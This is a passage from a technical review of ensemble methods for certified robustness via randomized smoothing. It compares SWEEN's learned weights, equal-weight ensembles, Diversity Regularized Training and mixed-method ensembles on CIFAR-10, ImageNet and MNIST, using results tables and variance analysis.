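A standard sampling argument shows how many members might be enough to approximate an ideal mixture of networks. Let C be the largest ratio between a network's weight in the mixture and its probability under random training. If we draw k networks by random training and weight each in proportion to its own ratio, the root-mean-square error in a class probability is at most √(C/k). For a mixture with C = 10, six members give a bound of 1.29, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take 100,000 members. Liu and colleagues also derive explicit bounds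 on the number of members, but their largest experiments used a handful of networks.

The result also compares ensembles only with other mixtures from the same family, so if the family contains only weak networks, the "optimal" ensemble will be weak too. Cross-entropy is also a doubtful substitute for the ACR. The ACR rewards confidence on easy images, as Sun and colleagues showed, while minimizing cross-entropy gives more weight to members that do well on hard ones. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the cross-entropy by 0.29, but raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers it by only 0.009. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) repeats the claim that training can find the optimal SWEEN model under mild assumptions. With six members the assumptions are far from mild, and the case for SWEEN rests on its experiments.

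### Measured gains and training time

Liu and colleagues tested SWEEN on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, comparing each ensemble with the upper envelope of its members, the highest certified accuracy that any member reaches at each radius. This is a stricter test than beating one network, because different members can be best at small and at large radii. They report that SWEEN beat the envelope by a large margin.

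On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, SWEEN-6, an ensemble of six networks with different architectures, had an ACR of 0.680, against 0.574 for its best member, an 18% gain. An ensemble of eight ResNet110s reached 0.691 against 0.581, a 19% gain. At the same noise level, Horváth and colleagues averaged ten Gaussian-trained ResNet110s with equal weights and raised the ACR from 0.535 to 0.648, a 21% gain. The two papers started from networks of different strength, so the gains are only roughly comparable, but they provide no evidence that learned weights account for much of SWEEN's improvement.

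SWEEN can also save training time. Liu and colleagues trained an ensemble of small networks in 33.9 GPU-hours, compared with 49.4 for a single large network with a similar ACR. Fitting the weights adds little time because the members stay frozen, and the members can be trained in parallel.

Horváth and colleagues' equal-weight results support this only for some training methods. With Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, three ResNet20s had an ACR of 0.486, against 0.450 for one ResNet110. By their timings, the three small networks take about 1.2 hours to train, against 1.74 for the large one, and they also take less compute to certify. With Consistency training, it took five ResNet20s to match the ResNet110 (0.547 against 0.546), and the five take 3.85 hours to train, against 3.31. The saving depends on how much a larger network gains from its extra layers, and Gaussian-trained networks gained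 little, since a single ResNet20 already had an ACR of 0.434.

### Learned weights against equal weights

Horváth and colleagues compared ways of combining the same ten ResNet110s on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. They learned one weight per member on a separate set of images and applied the weights to the raw scores. They also tried averaging probabilities instead of raw scores, and hard voting, in which each member votes for its top class and the ensemble returns the class with the most votes. The accuracy columns give certified accuracy at radius 0.5, in percent.

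| Combination | Gaussian: ACR | Gaussian: accuracy | Consistency: ACR | Consistency: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 0.450 | 45.6 | 0.546 | 57.2 |
| Equal weights, raw scores | 0.541 | 55.4 | 0.583 | 60.4 |
| Equal weights, probabilities | 0.540 | 55.2 | 0.584 | 60.6 |
| Learned weights, raw scores | 0.538 | 54.6 | 0.579 | 59.6 |
| Hard voting | 0.529 | 53.2 | 0.574 | 60.0 |

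Learned weights did slightly worse than equal ones under both training methods. The evaluation used 500 test images, so the gap of 0.8 percentage points at radius 0.5 corresponds to four images. Even so, the comparison rules out a large benefit from learned weights for ensembles of this kind. Averaging probabilities, as SWEEN does, made no difference. Hard voting had the lowest ACR.

Theory predicts this result for members that differ only in their seeds. If every member's margin has the same mean and the same variance V, and every pair has correlation ζ, a weighted average has variance

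V · (ζ + (1 − ζ) · Σ w²),

where Σ w² is the sum of the squared weights. Equal weights make that sum as small as possible, namely 1/k. Any other choice behaves like a smaller ensemble with 1/Σ w² members. If ten members have two weights of 0.2 and eight of 0.075, the ensemble reduces variance only as much as eight equally weighted members would. Learned weights inevitably deviate somewhat from equality, because the fit picks up chance differences in the held-out images.

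Weights help more when the members' margins differ in size. Suppose two members' margins vary equally over the noise, with a mean of 1 for the stronger member and m for the weaker. The weaker member should get a positive weight only if m is greater than the noise correlation ζ. With the correlation of 0.82 that Horváth and colleagues measured, its mean margin must be more than 82% of the stronger member's. The table assumes a standard deviation of 2 for each margin.

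| Weaker member's mean margin | Stronger member alone | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50σ | 0.39σ | 0.50σ |
| 0.9 | 0.50σ | 0.50σ | 0.50σ |
| 1.0 | 0.50σ | 0.52σ | 0.52σ |

With correlation this high, the best weights help mainly by removing a weak member, and they add almost nothing when the members are close in quality.

Equal weights can make an ensemble less accurate than its best member. At σ = 1.0, Horváth and colleagues combined ImageNet networks trained by SmoothAdv with attacks of different strengths. Two of the networks classified 39.4% and 32.0% of images correctly at radius zero, and their equal-weight ensemble classified 37.4% correctly. The ensemble's ACR was still slightly higher than the better member's, at 1.022 compared with 1.002. Learned weights would have the most room to improve on equal weights in ensembles like this one, but the comparison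 of combination methods above used only networks of one design and one training method.

SWEEN also uses the same weights for every image. If one member is better on animals and another on vehicles, no single set of weights works well for both. Weights that vary with the input could, but they may invalidate the robustness guarantee unless they depend only on the noisy copy of the image.

### Stopping before every member has run

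With CERTIFY's usual settings, SWEEN-6 needs 600,600 forward passes per image, six times as many as a single network. Liu and colleagues reduce this with an adaptive prediction rule. For each noisy copy, the rule runs the members one after another and keeps a running weighted average of their outputs. Once the average gives one class a high enough confidence, the rule records that class as the copy's vote and skips the remaining members.

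This cut the number of forward passes by 28% to 59%, depending on the setting, and lowered the ACR by 0.002 to 0.013. For an ensemble of six, that would leave about 246,000 to 432,000 passes per image. The largest drop in ACR is about an eighth of the 0.106 that SWEEN-6 gained over its best member at σ = 0.5.

Large savings come with some loss of accuracy. Stopping early loses no accuracy if the remaining members cannot change the answer, which happens once the leading class is ahead of every rival by more than the total weight still to come. With equal weights, this can happen only after more than half the members have run, so a rule that waits for this point always skips fewer than half of the passes. Unless a few members carry most of the weight, a saving of 59% therefore requires stopping while the outcome is still open, and on some copies the full ensemble would have voted differently.

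The stopping rule does not weaken the certificate, because whether it stops depends only on the noisy copy. The members, their order, their weights and the stopping rule therefore form one fixed base classifier. Horváth and colleagues, whose K-consensus rule stops once the first K members agree, also note that evaluating only part of an ensemble leaves the guarantee intact. But the certificate covers only the classifier with the stopping rule, so it does not apply if the full ensemble is used after certification.

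### Does SWEEN certify individual images?

Horváth and colleagues left SWEEN out of their numerical comparisons because, they argue, it does not certify individual inputs. They describe it as an ensemble of smoothed classifiers. In their view, the SWEEN results describe average robustness over a distribution of images, because Liu and colleagues do not correct for multiple testing or account for the confidence of their Monte Carlo sampling.

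This is a fair description of SWEEN's theory, since the γ-robustness index is an average over images and neither result bounds the radius for any particular image. It does not fit the experiments in the final version of the paper, from February 2021, where Liu and colleagues state that they certify with Cohen and colleagues' algorithms, using 100,000 votes and a failure probability of 0.001. Run on the weighted ensemble, CERTIFY gives each image its own radius with 99.9% confidence, as it does for one network or an equal-weight ensemble. The weights don't need to be optimal for this and only need to be fixed before the noise for certification is drawn.

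CERTIFY needs no multiple-testing correction because it computes only one lower bound for the whole ensemble. A correction would make sense if someone estimated p_A separately for each smoothed member and then combined the estimates. With six members, six lower bounds would have to hold at once, each with a failure probability of about 0.00017 instead of 0.001. Even then, the correction would have little effect. For a member that wins 80,000 of 100,000 votes, it would lower the bound from 0.7961 to 0.7955 and shorten the radius by about 0.001 at σ = 0.5.

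Another kind of multiple testing, across test images, does affect SWEEN's results, though the problem is not specific to SWEEN. A failure probability of 0.001 per image allows an average of up to ten invalid certificates in a test set of 10,000 images. Horváth and colleagues also use 0.001 per image in their main experiments, without correcting across images.

Part of the disagreement may be because Horváth and colleagues were judging an earlier version of the paper, which they cite under an earlier title, *Enhancing Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers via Weighted Model Ensembling*. In the final version, SWEEN's certificates are as strong as theirs.

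## Training the members to differ from one another

Horváth and colleagues estimate that independently trained networks respond to the same noise with a correlation of about 0.82. Averaging their outputs, with equal or learned weights, cannot remove the variance they share. Training might reduce it by penalizing the networks for responding alike. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a penalty for randomized smoothing, in a method called Diversity Regularized Training (DRT).

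### Earlier diversity penalties

Diversity training began as a defence against particular attacks, with no guarantee. A perturbation that fools one network often fools others trained for the same task, so an ensemble of similar networks offers little protection. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce this transfer by making the members disagree about the wrong classes. For each member, they drop the probability of the correct class and scale the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1. Their diversity score is the squared volume that these vectors span, which is 1 when the vectors are all at right angles and 0 when two of them coincide. Members can score highly and still agree on the correct class. The method also rewards the ensemble for keeping some probability on the other classes. Pang and colleagues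 prove that without this second reward, the best solution gives the correct class a probability of 1, as it would with no diversity score.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) instead penalizes members for having similar loss gradients with respect to the image. Each gradient points in the direction that raises that member's loss fastest, so if two gradients point the same way, one perturbation raises both losses. The penalty is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine similarity between any two members' gradients. With five 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 28.8% to 58.4% under a one-step attack that could change each pixel value by 0.03, while accuracy on clean images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. A stronger attack with a limit of 0.09 still cut accuracy to 11.7%. In all these tests, the attacker had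 no access to the ensemble's parameters and computed the perturbations on a substitute. A better-informed attacker could do more damage, so Yang and colleagues looked for a version that improves a certificate.

### A two-member example

Yang and colleagues study two ways of combining members. A weighted ensemble averages the members' class probabilities, with equal weights as a special case. For each noisy copy, a max-margin ensemble returns the top class of the member with the widest gap between its top class and its runner-up. The choice of member depends only on the noisy copy, so CERTIFY applies unchanged.

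To see why the direction of the gradients matters, suppose there are two classes and two members. At x, each member gives the correct class a margin of 0.4, which falls by 0.8 per unit of distance in that member's steepest direction. If the margins are linear, a perturbation of length 0.5 in a member's steepest direction brings that member's margin to zero.

If the two steepest directions coincide, the same perturbation also fools the average. If they are at right angles, a perturbation that brings one member's margin to zero leaves the other's at 0.4, so the attacker has to move 0.5 in each direction, a total distance of 0.71. If they are opposite, one member gains whatever the other loses, and the average margin stays at 0.4. For an angle θ between the gradients, the average's radius is 0.5/cos(θ/2).

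| Angle between gradients | Cosine | Radius of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.50 |
| 35° | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.71 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 1.00 |

Doubling both margins also doubles every radius in the table. The max-margin ensemble makes the same predictions as the average here, because with two members and two classes the member with the wider gap also determines the sign of the sum.

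The linear approximation fails at longer distances. With opposite gradients, it implies an unlimited radius, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The second member's margin stops growing at a distance of 0.75, while the first member's keeps falling, and the average reaches zero at 1.75. The gradients at x do not capture this change in slope, so an argument based on them also needs a limit on how sharply the functions can curve.

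### The robustness conditions

Yang and colleagues call a function β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. Take one rival class, and let M be the ensemble's margin over it at x and G the length of that margin's gradient. For a weighted ensemble of β-smooth members that classifies x correctly, with weights that add up to 1, they prove that:

- the answer cannot change within distance r if M ≥ r·G + β·r² for every rival;
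- the answer can stay the same throughout that distance only if M ≥ r·G − β·r² for every rival.

Moving a distance r in the worst direction lowers a linear margin by r·G, and the term β·r² allows for curvature. (A margin is the difference between two probabilities, so its gradient can change by 2β per unit of distance, and the usual Taylor remainder halves this.)

The conditions for a max-margin ensemble of two members have almost the same form. M is now the mean of the two members' margins, and G is the length of their mean gradient. The inequalities must hold for every pair of rival classes, because the members may confuse the correct class with different classes. The necessary condition also assumes that each member ranks the correct class first or second everywhere within distance r. Yang and colleagues have no proof for three or more members, because the maximum is hard to express through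 smooth functions.

They summarize these results by calling diverse gradients and large margins "sufficient and necessary" for a robust ensemble, which is stronger than what the inequalities establish. The sufficient and necessary conditions differ by 2β·r², and the theorem does not determine whether ensembles that fall between them are robust. Diversity is also only one way to make G small, since members with parallel but short gradients can satisfy the conditions too.

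### The smoothness that Gaussian noise supplies

An ordinary neural network can bend very sharply, which makes its β so large that the conditions are useless. Averaging the network's output over Gaussian noise limits β. Yang and colleagues prove that if f takes values between 0 and 1, its average over noise of standard deviation σ is (2/σ²)-smooth, however sharply f bends. The second derivative of the averaged function along any direction equals the average of f(x + ε) · (z² − 1)/σ², where z is the noise along that direction in units of σ. Since f is at most 1 and z² averages 1, the z² and −1 terms each contribute at most 1/σ² in absolute value.

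The two terms partly cancel, so the bound is loose. The largest possible second derivative is about 0.48/σ². Yang and colleagues show by example that no bound below 0.24/σ² can hold.

The sufficient and necessary conditions are informative only at small radii. A margin between probabilities is at most 1, so with β = 2/σ² no ensemble can meet the sufficient condition beyond r = 0.71σ. Smoothing also limits the gradient of a margin to 0.80/σ, so every ensemble that classifies x correctly meets the necessary condition from r = 0.40σ onwards. With β = 0.48/σ², these limits rise to 1.44σ and 1.65σ, still below the 3.81σ that CERTIFY can reach. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem becomes coarse at large radii and rely on experiments there.

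The same limits apply to their result that an ensemble is more robust than its members "under mild conditions". For example, if two members each have a margin of 0.5 and a radius of 0.15σ, and β = 2/σ², the theorem guarantees a gain only if the members' gradients are at least 67° apart.

The theory also describes probabilities averaged over the noise, whereas CERTIFY counts votes. Yang and colleagues treat the vote share as an approximation of the averaged probability. They use the theory only to design the training, and they certify the finished ensemble with Cohen and colleagues' procedure, so the approximation does not affect the validity of any certificate.

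They also analysed the reverse order, in which each member is smoothed separately and the system outputs the prediction of the member with the highest vote share at x. A perturbation can change which member that is. When all members are right, the guaranteed radius is only the mean of the largest and smallest member radii. With two members certified to 1.0 and 0.4, it is 0.7, which is less than the better member achieves alone. Combining the members on each noisy copy before smoothing avoids this loss.

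### The two penalties

DRT turns G and M into training penalties. Let mᵢ be member i's margin on a noisy training image, meaning its probability for the correct class minus its probability for its own runner-up, and let ∇mᵢ be the gradient of that margin with respect to the image. For each pair of members, the penalties are:

- gradient diversity: GDᵢⱼ = ‖∇mᵢ + ∇mⱼ‖;
- confidence margin: CMᵢⱼ = −(mᵢ + mⱼ).

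The training loss is

L = Σ Lᵢ + ρ₁ · Σ GDᵢⱼ + ρ₂ · Σ CMᵢⱼ,

where Lᵢ is member i's ordinary loss and ρ₁ and ρ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The ordinary loss can be cross-entropy, as in Gaussian training, or the adversarial loss of SmoothAdv. The last two sums include only pairs in which both members classify the noisy copy correctly. On other copies at least one member has no positive margin to protect, and the ordinary loss has to correct it first. As a result, the penalties act mostly on easy images, which may favour large radii on those images over accuracy on hard ones.

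The gradient penalty depends on both the direction and the length of the gradients. Two gradients of length 0.8 give a penalty of 1.6 if they are parallel, 1.13 at right angles and zero if they are opposite, and halving both lengths halves the penalty at any angle. Yang and colleagues chose this form because only shortening the gradients would hurt accuracy, while a penalty on only the cosine is hard to optimize. They also considered one penalty on the sum of all the members' gradients. That would match the theorem more closely, but it makes sense only when all members have the same runner-up, which is less common than two members having the same one, especially early in training.

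Three members form three pairs and ten members form 45, but each of the ten appears in only nine pairs, so training can update one member at a time. Every step computes the gradient of each margin with respect to the image and then backpropagates through that gradient. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues trained the members for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and then fine-tuned them with the penalties for another 90, which doubles the number of epochs compared with plain Gaussian training. They describe the overhead as small. They also report that DRT with Gaussian members reaches certified accuracy comparable to or higher than SmoothAdv's and trains about twice as fast, because it needs no adversarial attack. Certification takes the same amount of computation as for any other ensemble of three.

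### Results by radius

The ensembles in all the experiments average three members with equal weights: small LeNet networks on MNIST, ResNet110s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50s on ImageNet. For each radius, Yang and colleagues report the best certified accuracy over several noise levels, so a row in the tables can combine results from several classifiers. The CIFAR-10 figures are percentages of 1,000 test images.

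| CIFAR-10 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, single network | 78.9 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
| Gaussian, plain ensemble | 80.8 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Gaussian, DRT ensemble | 81.5 | 57.9 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 16.4 |
| SmoothAdv, single network | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| SmoothAdv, plain ensemble | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
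| SmoothAdv, DRT ensemble | 72.6 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 20.3 |

DRT improves on the plain ensemble at every radius, with the largest gains at large radii. With Gaussian members at r = 1.5, DRT adds 9.0 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for plain ensembling.

It is less clear that this gain comes from diversity. Yang and colleagues' comparison includes a single MACER network, which certifies 55.6% at r = 0.5, 35.0% at r = 1.0, 23.4% at r = 1.5 and 17.5% at r = 2.0. It is within about two points of the Gaussian DRT ensemble at all four radii and ahead at two, and it takes a third of the computation to certify. Much of what DRT adds to Gaussian members may therefore be a gain that a single network could get from better training. The results with SmoothAdv members are stronger evidence for DRT, since those networks already had robust training and still gained 6.1 points at r = 1.5.

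On ImageNet, with 500 test images, the gain at large radii comes with a loss at small ones.

| ImageNet | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, single network | 57.2 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| Gaussian, plain ensemble | 58.2 | 47.2 | 38.6 | 21.6 | 14.4 |
| Gaussian, DRT ensemble | 52.2 | 46.8 | 41.8 | 24.2 | 18.4 |
| SmoothAdv, single network | 54.6 | 49.0 | 43.8 | 27.0 | 20.4 |
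| SmoothAdv, plain ensemble | 55.2 | 50.2 | 44.4 | 28.2 | 22.0 |
| SmoothAdv, DRT ensemble | 49.8 | 46.6 | 44.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |

At radius zero, both DRT ensembles score about five points lower than a single network with the same base training. Cohen and colleagues' earlier single network at σ = 0.25 also did better than both ensembles at r = 0 and r = 0.5.

On MNIST, DRT's largest gain is at r = 2.5, where a single Gaussian network certifies 11.5% of images, a plain ensemble 12.9% and a DRT ensemble 29.0%. With SmoothAdv members, they certify 24.0%, 24.9% and 34.8%. Yang and colleagues chose the best penalty strengths and noise level separately for each radius. With Gaussian members at σ = 0.5, they tried 15 combinations of ρ₁ and ρ₂. Picking the highest of many results on the same test images favours DRT and hides the accuracy each ensemble loses at other radii. At σ = 1.0, the DRT max-margin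 ensemble certified 91.3% of images at radius zero, 73.3% at r = 1.0 and 29.1% at r = 2.5, while the plain max-margin ensemble certified 96.4%, 80.8% and 12.7%. DRT was ahead only from about r = 1.75.

To test each penalty separately, Yang and colleagues set ρ₁ or ρ₂ to zero and tuned the other on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each penalty helped by itself, the gradient penalty mattered more at large radii, and the two together did best at every radius. The test does not show whether the gradient penalty helped by shortening gradients or by making them point in different directions, since it can do both. Yang and colleagues also adapted the penalties of Pang and colleagues and of Kariyappa and Qureshi to noisy training images. DRT's certified accuracy at large radii was 6 to 10 percentage points higher than with those penalties.

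The combination rule made little difference. Weighted and max-margin ensembles were within one percentage point of each other at every radius on all three datasets. Yang and colleagues' theory predicts that the max-margin rule does better when the same perturbations tend to fool all the members, and that averaging does better when they do not. The theory assumes that the members' scores are independent over the noise, which they are not. In a test on 1,000 images, its criterion could tell an image that favored max-margin from one that favored averaging 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. SWEEN ensembles, which learn their weights, were never more than 0.8 points ahead of equal-weight ensembles of the same size on CIFAR-10.

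### Why "marginal" and "21%" can both be right

Yang and colleagues motivate DRT by claiming that standard ensembles usually improve certified robustness by less than 2%, while Horváth and colleagues report improvements of up to 21%. The two groups worked at the same time, as *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) notes, and neither used the other's method as a baseline.

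Much of the disagreement comes from the papers' use of different units. Yang and colleagues report gains in percentage points of certified accuracy, while the 21% is a relative increase in ACR. Relative increases look large when the starting value is low. For example, Horváth and colleagues also report a 45% gain in certified accuracy at r = 1.75, where it rises from 6.6% to 9.6% of images. The table lists comparable results from the two papers.

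| Setting | Members | Single network | Ensemble | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv, r = 1.5 (Yang) | 3 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 2.3 | 11% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv, r = 1.5 (Horváth) | 10 | 28.0 | 30.4 | 2.4 | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian, r = 1.0 (Yang) | 3 | 23.1 | 29.2 | 6.1 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian, r = 1.0 (Horváth) | 10 | 22.0 | 29.8 | 7.8 | 35% |
| ImageNet, Gaussian, r = 2.0 (Yang) | 3 | 19.6 | 21.6 | 2.0 | 10% |
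| ImageNet, Gaussian, r = 2.0 (Horváth) | 3 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 3.8 | 20% |

The gain from ensembling depends most on how the members are trained. Yang and colleagues' example of a marginal gain, in the top row, uses SmoothAdv members, and Horváth and colleagues found almost the same gain for such members. Horváth and colleagues' 21% gain in ACR came from ten Gaussian members at σ = 0.5. At that noise level, ACR rose by only 3% for SmoothAdv members and 7% for Consistency members. Yang and colleagues' own Gaussian ensembles on CIFAR-10 gained more than two points at five of the nine radii they list, and up to 6.2. The description "usually less than 2%" fits their MNIST and ImageNet results better.

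Ensemble size explains less, because Horváth and colleagues found that three to five members give most of the gain. The formula for the variance of an average predicts this when members are highly correlated. Seven more members still give some further gain, and probably account for part of the difference between the two Gaussian rows for CIFAR-10.

Horváth and colleagues compare networks and ensembles at one noise level σ, whereas Yang and colleagues use the best σ for each radius, which improves the results of both the single network and the ensemble. Their results can still be put on a similar scale because the ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results with Gaussian-trained members, the area between radius 0 and 2 grows by about 11% from the single network to the plain ensemble, and by a further 17% with DRT. With SmoothAdv members,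 the gains are about 6% and 9%. Plain ensembling therefore accounts for a substantial part of the total gain even in Yang and colleagues' data.

The ImageNet rows are the closest match, with three ResNet50s and the same training in both papers. The noise level must be σ = 1.0 in both, because CERTIFY cannot return a radius above 1.91 at σ = 0.5. The single networks are nearly equal, but Horváth and colleagues' gain from ensembling is almost twice as large. The difference is about nine of the 500 test images, which could come from chance or details of training.

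### Gradient diversity and the correlation ζ

For linear members, having diverse gradients is equivalent to having margins with low correlation. If member i has gradient gᵢ and its margin on a noisy copy is its margin at x plus gᵢ · ε, then the covariance of two members' margins over the noise is σ² times the dot product of their gradients. If the gradients have equal length, the correlation ζ is the cosine of the angle θ between them. The measured correlation of 0.82 corresponds to an angle of 35°, the second row of the table for the two-member example. Averaging two members multiplies the variance by (1 + ζ)/2, which equals cos²(θ/2), so it multiplies the radius by 1/cos(θ/2), as in that example.

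Real networks do not respond linearly to the noise, so the correlation ζ between two members' scores also depends on curved and irregular responses that cancel out of the noise-averaged gradient. Two members can have identical averaged gradients and still have a ζ well below 1. Averaging their scores then makes the votes more consistent across noise samples, an effect that the gradient conditions do not capture.

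The DRT penalty measures the gradient separately on each noisy copy of the input, while the theory only requires the gradient of the noise-averaged margin to be small. The average length of a set of vectors is at least the length of their average, so the penalty still limits the quantity in the theorem. But it also suppresses irregular local slopes that would have cancelled in the average, which may reduce accuracy somewhat.

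A ratio such as ζ also does not depend on the overall scale of the gradients or margins. In the linear model, halving the length of both gradients or doubling both margins doubles the radius but leaves ζ unchanged. DRT rewards both changes, so a DRT ensemble could improve a great deal while its members remained as correlated as before.

Finally, the members' gradients can point in opposite directions, which corresponds to the negative ζ that Horváth and colleagues leave out. Three gradients can all be 120° apart, with a cosine of −0.5, but those of a larger ensemble cannot. Accurate networks also tend to respond alike to the same noise, and members with opposed gradients would have to rely on different features of the image to recognize the same class.

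## Combining networks trained in different ways

Diversity Regularized Training adds penalties during training to make members respond less alike. Combining networks trained with different methods, such as SmoothAdv and MACER, takes less compute and may also make their responses to noise less correlated. Such a mixture beats an ensemble whose members differ only by seed if the correlation is lower and the members are almost equally good. In published tests, the gains over same-method ensembles are small, and a weak member often cancels them.

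Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, extended Horváth and colleagues' variance analysis to mixed ensembles and tested several mixtures, under the name EsbRS. (They are a different group from the authors of SWEEN.)

### The variance of a mixed ensemble

Horváth and colleagues' formula assumes that all members have the same mean margin and variance, and that every pair has the same correlation. Networks from different training methods need not satisfy any of this. For one rival class and weights w₁ to w_k, the ensemble's margin has variance

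Σ w_l² · Var(z^l) + 2 · Σ w_l · w_m · Cov(z^l, z^m),

where z^l is member l's margin and the second sum covers each pair once. With equal weights this becomes c̄ + (v̄ − c̄)/k, where v̄ is the members' average variance and c̄ is the average covariance over all pairs.

Liu, Hoang and colleagues replace these averages with maxima. They write α for the largest variance of any member and β for the largest covariance between any two, which gives the upper bound β + (α − β)/k. This bound never rises as the ensemble grows, because β cannot exceed α. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the covariance of two quantities is at most the square root of the product of their variances, so it never exceeds the larger variance. For variances of 1 and 4, the covariance is at most 2. The paper argues that if β exceeds α, the bound grows with k and averaging can do harm, but that case cannot occur.

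Averaging can still give a worse result than using the better member alone when the members are unequal. Suppose two members have the same mean margin, 1, but variances of 1 and 4, with a covariance of 0.5. The equal-weight average has variance (1 + 4 + 2 · 0.5)/4 = 1.5, which is higher than the better member's variance of 1.

| Classifier | Variance of the margin | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Better member alone | 1.00 | 1.00σ |
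| Worse member alone | 4.00 | 0.50σ |
| Equal weights | 1.50 | 0.82σ |
| Best weights (0.875 and 0.125) | 0.94 | 1.03σ |

The α–β bound does not reflect this loss. Here α is 4 and β is 0.5, so the bound falls from 4 for one member to 2.25 for two, which looks like an improvement because the bound starts from the worse member.

If two members have equal mean margins, their average has lower variance than the better member only if b + 2c < 3a, where a is the smaller variance, b the larger and c the covariance. If the margins are uncorrelated, averaging helps as long as the worse member's standard deviation is less than about 73% larger than the better one's. At a correlation of 0.82, which Horváth and colleagues measured for noise, that limit falls to about 10%. High correlation leaves little variance to remove, so adding even a slightly noisier member can make the result worse than using the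 better member alone.

Variance also has to be judged relative to the mean. Doubling all of a network's scores changes none of its votes but quadruples the variance of its margin. Different training methods can produce scores on different scales, and the network with the larger scale has more influence on an average of raw scores. Liu, Hoang and colleagues average probabilities instead, which limits this effect because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. However, their lower bound on p_A uses the smallest mean margin among the members rather than the ensemble's own mean margin, so a strong member's larger mean margin does not raise the bound. They also derive the members' weights from the bound, separately for each input.

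### How much a lower correlation can bring

Combining networks trained by different methods helps by lowering their average covariance. Liu, Hoang and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to β, the largest covariance between any two networks, arguing that β shrinks if networks from different methods covary less than networks from the same method. But an ensemble of three networks from two methods still contains a pair from the same method, so β does not shrink.

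Suppose an ensemble has three members whose margins each have mean 1 and variance 1. If all three come from one method and every pair has a covariance of 0.82, their average has variance 0.88. Replacing one of them with a network from another method, whose covariance with the other two is 0.70, lowers the variance to 0.83 and increases the radius by about 3%. This gain vanishes if the new member's mean margin is 9% smaller than the others'.

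The covariances in this example are assumed. Liu, Hoang and colleagues do not report measured covariances between their training methods, so their experiments test whether mixtures perform better but do not explain why.

### Mixing AdvMacer, SmoothAdv and MACER

Their mixtures include a method of their own, AdvMacer, which first runs SmoothAdv's attack to find a perturbed version of each training image. It then applies MACER's loss at the perturbed image. This loss is a classification loss plus a penalty if the estimated radius there falls short of a target. Training a 110-layer network at σ = 0.5 with AdvMacer took 15.5 hours, the same as with SmoothAdv, while MACER took 32.8 hours because it needs 440 epochs instead of 150.

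The table gives the ACR on 500 CIFAR-10 test images, with equal weights and Cohen and colleagues' usual settings for CERTIFY.

| Members | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SmoothAdv | 0.541 | 0.735 | 0.758 |
| 1 MACER | 0.518 | 0.682 | 0.768 |
| 1 AdvMacer | 0.554 | 0.742 | 0.794 |
| 3 SmoothAdv | 0.576 | 0.777 | 0.801 |
| 3 AdvMacer | 0.583 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
| 1 AdvMacer + 2 SmoothAdv | 0.572 | 0.783 | 0.810 |
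| 2 AdvMacer + 1 MACER | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.801 |
| 1 AdvMacer + 2 MACER | 0.570 | 0.723 | 0.760 |

An ensemble that mixes AdvMacer and SmoothAdv networks scores 0.783 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.772 for three AdvMacer networks. At σ = 0.25 the mixture scores lower, 0.572 compared with 0.583. The paper reports ensembles of three SmoothAdv networks only in its appendix. At σ = 0.5 the three-SmoothAdv ensemble scores 0.777, so the mixture leads the best same-method ensemble by 0.006, less than 1%. At σ = 1.0 the lead is 0.005.

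Leads this small could come from the choice of random seeds. Horváth and colleagues trained 50 ResNet20s with each of two methods at σ = 0.25 and found that the standard deviation of the ACR was about 0.005 for single networks and about 0.002 for ensembles of five. The spread is probably wider at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, where the radii are larger. Liu, Hoang and colleagues give only one figure for each mixture.

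They describe mixed ensembles as "universally better" based on a plot for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, but their other results contradict this. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, no mixture beat an ensemble of three AdvMacer networks. The best mixture tied at σ = 0.25 (0.582) and lost at σ = 0.5 (0.583 against 0.588).

Adding MACER networks often gave worse results than adding nothing. At σ = 0.5, an ensemble of two AdvMacer networks and one MACER network has an ACR of 0.728, while a single AdvMacer network has an ACR of 0.742 and needs a third of the forward passes. The same ensembles do less badly on certified accuracy.

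| σ = 0.5 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AdvMacer | 58.4 | 48.6 | 39.8 | 27.0 |
| 1 MACER | 63.4 | 47.6 | 34.6 | 20.6 |
| 3 AdvMacer | 58.8 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 28.8 |
| 2 AdvMacer + 1 MACER | 63.6 | 50.4 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
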